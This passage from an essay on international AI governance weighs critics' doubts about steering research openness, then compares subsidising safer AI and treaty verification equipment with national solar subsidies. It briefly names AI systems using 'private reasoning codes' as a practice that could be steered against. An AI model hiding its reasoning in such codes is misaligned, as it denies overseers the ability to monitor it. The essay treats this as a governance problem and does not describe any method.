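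A critic in the Plan A discussion imagined how steering could fail even with more openness. In this scenario, an Indian company publishes a method that makes its AI smoother to use, and researchers slowly realise that it also makes the AI smarter. By the time an American regulator with 200 staff raises the matter, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method. The critic guessed that regulation could slow research by at most about half, and would rather control chips and the factories that make them. One of the plan's writers has conceded on a podcast that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulation, not publication.

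Another reader feared that open research would lead to an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted limits on what researchers may publish. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies that such sudden advances have been rare. Their rarity is reassuring about any single year, but less so about a decade in which billions of expert-level AI systems are doing research.

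Steering looks workable for a few visible practices, such as private reasoning codes. It looks much harder for general improvements in data and training, which account for much of AI's progress and help both safe and unsafe systems.

### Solar power without a treaty

Governments made solar power cheap mainly through national subsidies. Harstad and colleagues note that climate treaties traditionally left investment in green technology to each country, and that the European Union and China invested heavily anyway. Carbon pricing has had modest effects by comparison. Barrett (2022) cites estimates in *Getting to Zero* that the European Union's carbon market cut emissions by 3.8 per cent between 2008 and 2016. He favours technology standards and research aimed at particular industries. *Towards a Better Climate Treaty* similarly proposes that countries jointly fund basic energy research, which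 would not require enforcing limits on emissions.

Governments could do the same for AI without waiting for a treaty. They could pay for research on safer designs, or promise to buy systems that met a safety standard, much as Germany promised to buy solar power. Countries that subsidised solar panels did not fall behind their rivals by using them, but a country that bought safer AI might if it were weaker than the AI its rivals used. Subsidies would also leave the hazardous version on sale. Coal plants that keep running alongside solar farms do their damage gradually, but a few developers that kept building dangerous AI could cause a catastrophe however many others had switched.

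Subsidies could still help an agreement get started. If the easy use in the three-round example cost 2.5 at first, the states would agree to nothing, so the treaty would produce no research. Public money that brought the cost below 2 would make the first target acceptable. Verification equipment is a good use for that money because it is close to ready, has few buyers without a treaty, and does little to make AI more capable.
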